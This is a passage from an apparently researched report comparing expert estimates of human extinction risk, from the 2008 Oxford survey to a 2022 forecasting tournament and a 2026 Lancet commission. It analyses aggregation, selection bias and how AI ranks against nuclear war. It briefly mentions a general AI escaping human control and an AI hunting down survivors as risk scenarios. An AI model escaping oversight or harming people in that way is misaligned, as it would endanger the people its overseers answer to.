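AI's tie for first place also depends on how the questionnaire divided the risks. It listed nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents separately but had only one entry for AI. Together, the two nanotechnology risks come to about 5.5%, half a percentage point more than AI. In 2002, Bostrom had ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and superintelligence fourth, so AI had moved up by 2008 but had not clearly overtaken nanotechnology.

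The eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them happened would be

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 16.4%.

Both figures are below the 19% that respondents gave for the overall risk, and the real gap is probably larger because the categories overlap. "All wars" includes nuclear war, and could include wars fought with nanotechnology weapons or engineered germs. If every war that killed everyone involved a weapon from another row, the "all wars" row would add nothing, and the sum would be about 13.6%.

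Unlisted dangers could account for the remaining points, about five. Several respondents added a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, ecological collapse and unknown threats, and others mentioned asteroids and physics research. In his blog post, Sandberg included "other bangs", meaning causes of extinction that nobody has thought of, among the main concerns at the conference. He argued that if disasters explain why we see no alien civilisations, those disasters must be very large and hard to predict, even for people who suspect they are coming.

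The gap may also come from adding medians. Suppose there are three risks, and each of three people gives a different one a 12% chance and the other two 1% each. Each person's total is 14%. But the median for every risk is 1%, so the medians add up to only 3%. The same thing could happen with a group of specialists if each thought the danger they studied was the most likely.

Two of the medians look inconsistent. The median estimate was a 5% chance that nanotechnology weapons would kill everyone, but only 4% for all wars combined. The estimates are compatible if respondents expected terrorists or lone attackers to use some of the weapons. Otherwise, the medians must reflect inconsistent answers or different groups of respondents.

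### Who answered, and how much their answers are worth

People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably take catastrophes more seriously than people who stay away. This effect can be large. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 93% of 89 people who came to an event at Harvard already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in surveys with the same wording.

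The people who stay away are not necessarily right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be unconcerned because they have not studied the arguments, or they may have had good reasons not to worry and so never studied them.

The selection of respondents could have affected both the ranking of the risks and the size of the estimates. An interest in disasters would tend to raise the estimates for every risk. Bostrom's institute ran the conference, and ties to his circle would raise the estimates for AI and nanotechnology in particular. But most of the speakers specialised in other dangers, and a minority with extreme views cannot move a median very far. Without a list of respondents, it is hard to know which consideration matters more.

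Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They named two likely biases besides ordinary optimism and pessimism. The first is unpacking bias, the tendency to assign a higher total probability to causes listed separately than to the same causes grouped together. It might have raised the estimates for individual risks relative to the overall estimate of 19%, although they still add up to less than that. The second is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge something likely because examples come easily to mind. Participants who filled in the form late in the conference would have just heard vivid lectures on AI and molecular manufacturing, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not say when people answered.

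On his blog, Sandberg wrote that asking people for likelihoods can lead them to confuse probability with concern. He listed bioweapons, nanoweapons and superintelligence together as top concerns, yet the median estimate for an engineered pandemic was less than half that for nanoweapons or superintelligence. He thought probability was behind practically every disagreement at the conference, partly because people had different time periods in mind.

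The survey's deadline of 2100 may have raised the rankings of AI and nanotechnology. Interviewed by Patterson (2008) in *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, Bostrom had put nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and pandemics high among the near- to mid-term dangers, and described nanotechnology and superintelligence as technologies that people might develop. Both would probably have ranked lower if the survey had asked only about risks up to 2030.

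The form also did not ask how likely it was that anyone would build a superintelligence by 2100. Two respondents could both answer 5% but disagree about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. One who thought there was a 50% chance of someone building it was giving it a 10% chance of killing everyone if built, while one who thought there was only a 10% chance was giving it a 50% chance. The first might support building AI carefully, and the second might want to ban it.

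The smallest figures in the table deserve the least trust. In one of the lectures, Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Sandberg warned that an estimate is suspect if it is much smaller than the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose someone puts extinction through nuclear terrorism at 0.03%, but has a one-in-100 chance of having overlooked something that would make the true figure 10%. The overall chance is then

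0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.13%,

more than four times the original estimate. The same correction would raise a 5% estimate only to 5.05%, so it makes little difference to AI's place.

On 21 July, the day after the conference ended, many of the participants attended a workshop on government policy. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists the workshop's recommendations, including that governments should assess these risks with methods such as prediction markets, peer review and the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The informal survey was much simpler.

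Respondents' advice to policymakers did not follow the ranking given by their median risk estimates. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to threaten human survival, and there was much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They disagreed about AI and nanotechnology: some wanted to avoid funding the research, while others wanted crash programmes to get the technologies into the right hands and use them against other risks. Respondents could therefore rank AI first and still take opposite sides in the argument between Joy and the early Yudkowsky.

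### AI against other extinction risks in later surveys

The newest comparison dates from October 2026, when a *Lancet* commission presented its findings at a summit in Berlin. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, describes the work as a three-year effort. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission's dozens of experts identified 17 leading threats to health and gave only two, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, "extinction potential" this century. An accompanying editorial described both as unlikely. The commission's classification is therefore closer to a ranking by severity than to the probabilities in the 2008 survey.

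The commission's AI category is also broader than the Oxford survey's. It includes AI-designed bioweapons and attacks on hospitals and banks, as well as a general AI that escapes human control. In the 2008 survey, an AI-designed bioweapon would have fallen under engineered pandemics. The commission took nuclear war more seriously than the speakers at Oxford had, partly because crop failures could cause famine in countries far from the fighting.

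The latest large expert survey to give comparable probabilities seems to be the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range predictions. They tried to persuade one another and could win money for accuracy. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. *Investigadores estiman el riesgo de extinción humana para el año 2100*, on the Argentine site Corsa Online, gives the figures for AI and nuclear war.

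| Extinction by 2100 | Oxford participants, 2008 | Specialists, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI ÷ nuclear war | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| All causes | 19% | 6% | 1% |

The absolute figures differ enormously, but all three groups put the risk from AI at roughly five times the risk from nuclear war. The similarity of the ratios is partly luck, since the 2022 specialists on AI and on nuclear war were different people. But AI still ranked above nuclear war after a change of method, a stricter choice of participants and fourteen years of AI research.

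The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, suggests that AI came first because it might hunt down survivors, whereas people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war. AI's rank again depended on the threshold. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI about 2%, but thought AI more likely to cause extinction. On those figures, about 18% of AI catastrophes would lead to extinction, compared with under 2% of nuclear ones. The Oxford medians imply 100% for AI.

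The tournament did not settle whether to trust the specialists' forecasts or the superforecasters'. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-range questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on them. AI ranked first among the risks, but the comparison did not include engineered pandemics. A comment in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a later analysis, explains that the main tournament had no questions on extinction through disease because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

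Several other surveys from 2026 could be mistaken for rankings of extinction risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts compared 24 risks from AI only with one another. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These estimates are not necessarily more alarming than the Oxford survey's 10% chance of a million deaths by 2100, because a loss of $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, and the experts may have been expecting expensive accidents with few deaths.

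A United Nations survey on the importance of 28 global risks drew about 1,300 responses. Respondents ranked failure to address climate change first, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*. But at the Oxford conference, Sandberg had called climate change far milder than most of the disasters under discussion. Both views can be right, since climate change may harm almost everyone but is unlikely to kill everyone.

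Since the 2008 survey, estimates of the risk from nanotechnology have fallen much further than estimates of the risk from AI have risen. Aird (2020) collected estimates made up to that year and warned that they were not very independent, because many of the estimators had seen one another's figures. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave nanotechnology a 0.01% chance of permanently ending civilisation or killing everyone within a century, and gave AI anything from 0 to 10%. In 2020 Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, close to the Oxford figure for extinction. He attributed 10 percentage points of that to AI, 3 to engineered pandemics, and 2 to all the human-made dangers he had not listed separately, including nanotechnology. The *Lancet* commission's 17 threats, which Business Today's *Humanity’s 2100 survival warning* lists in full,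 include obesity and high blood pressure but not nanotechnology.
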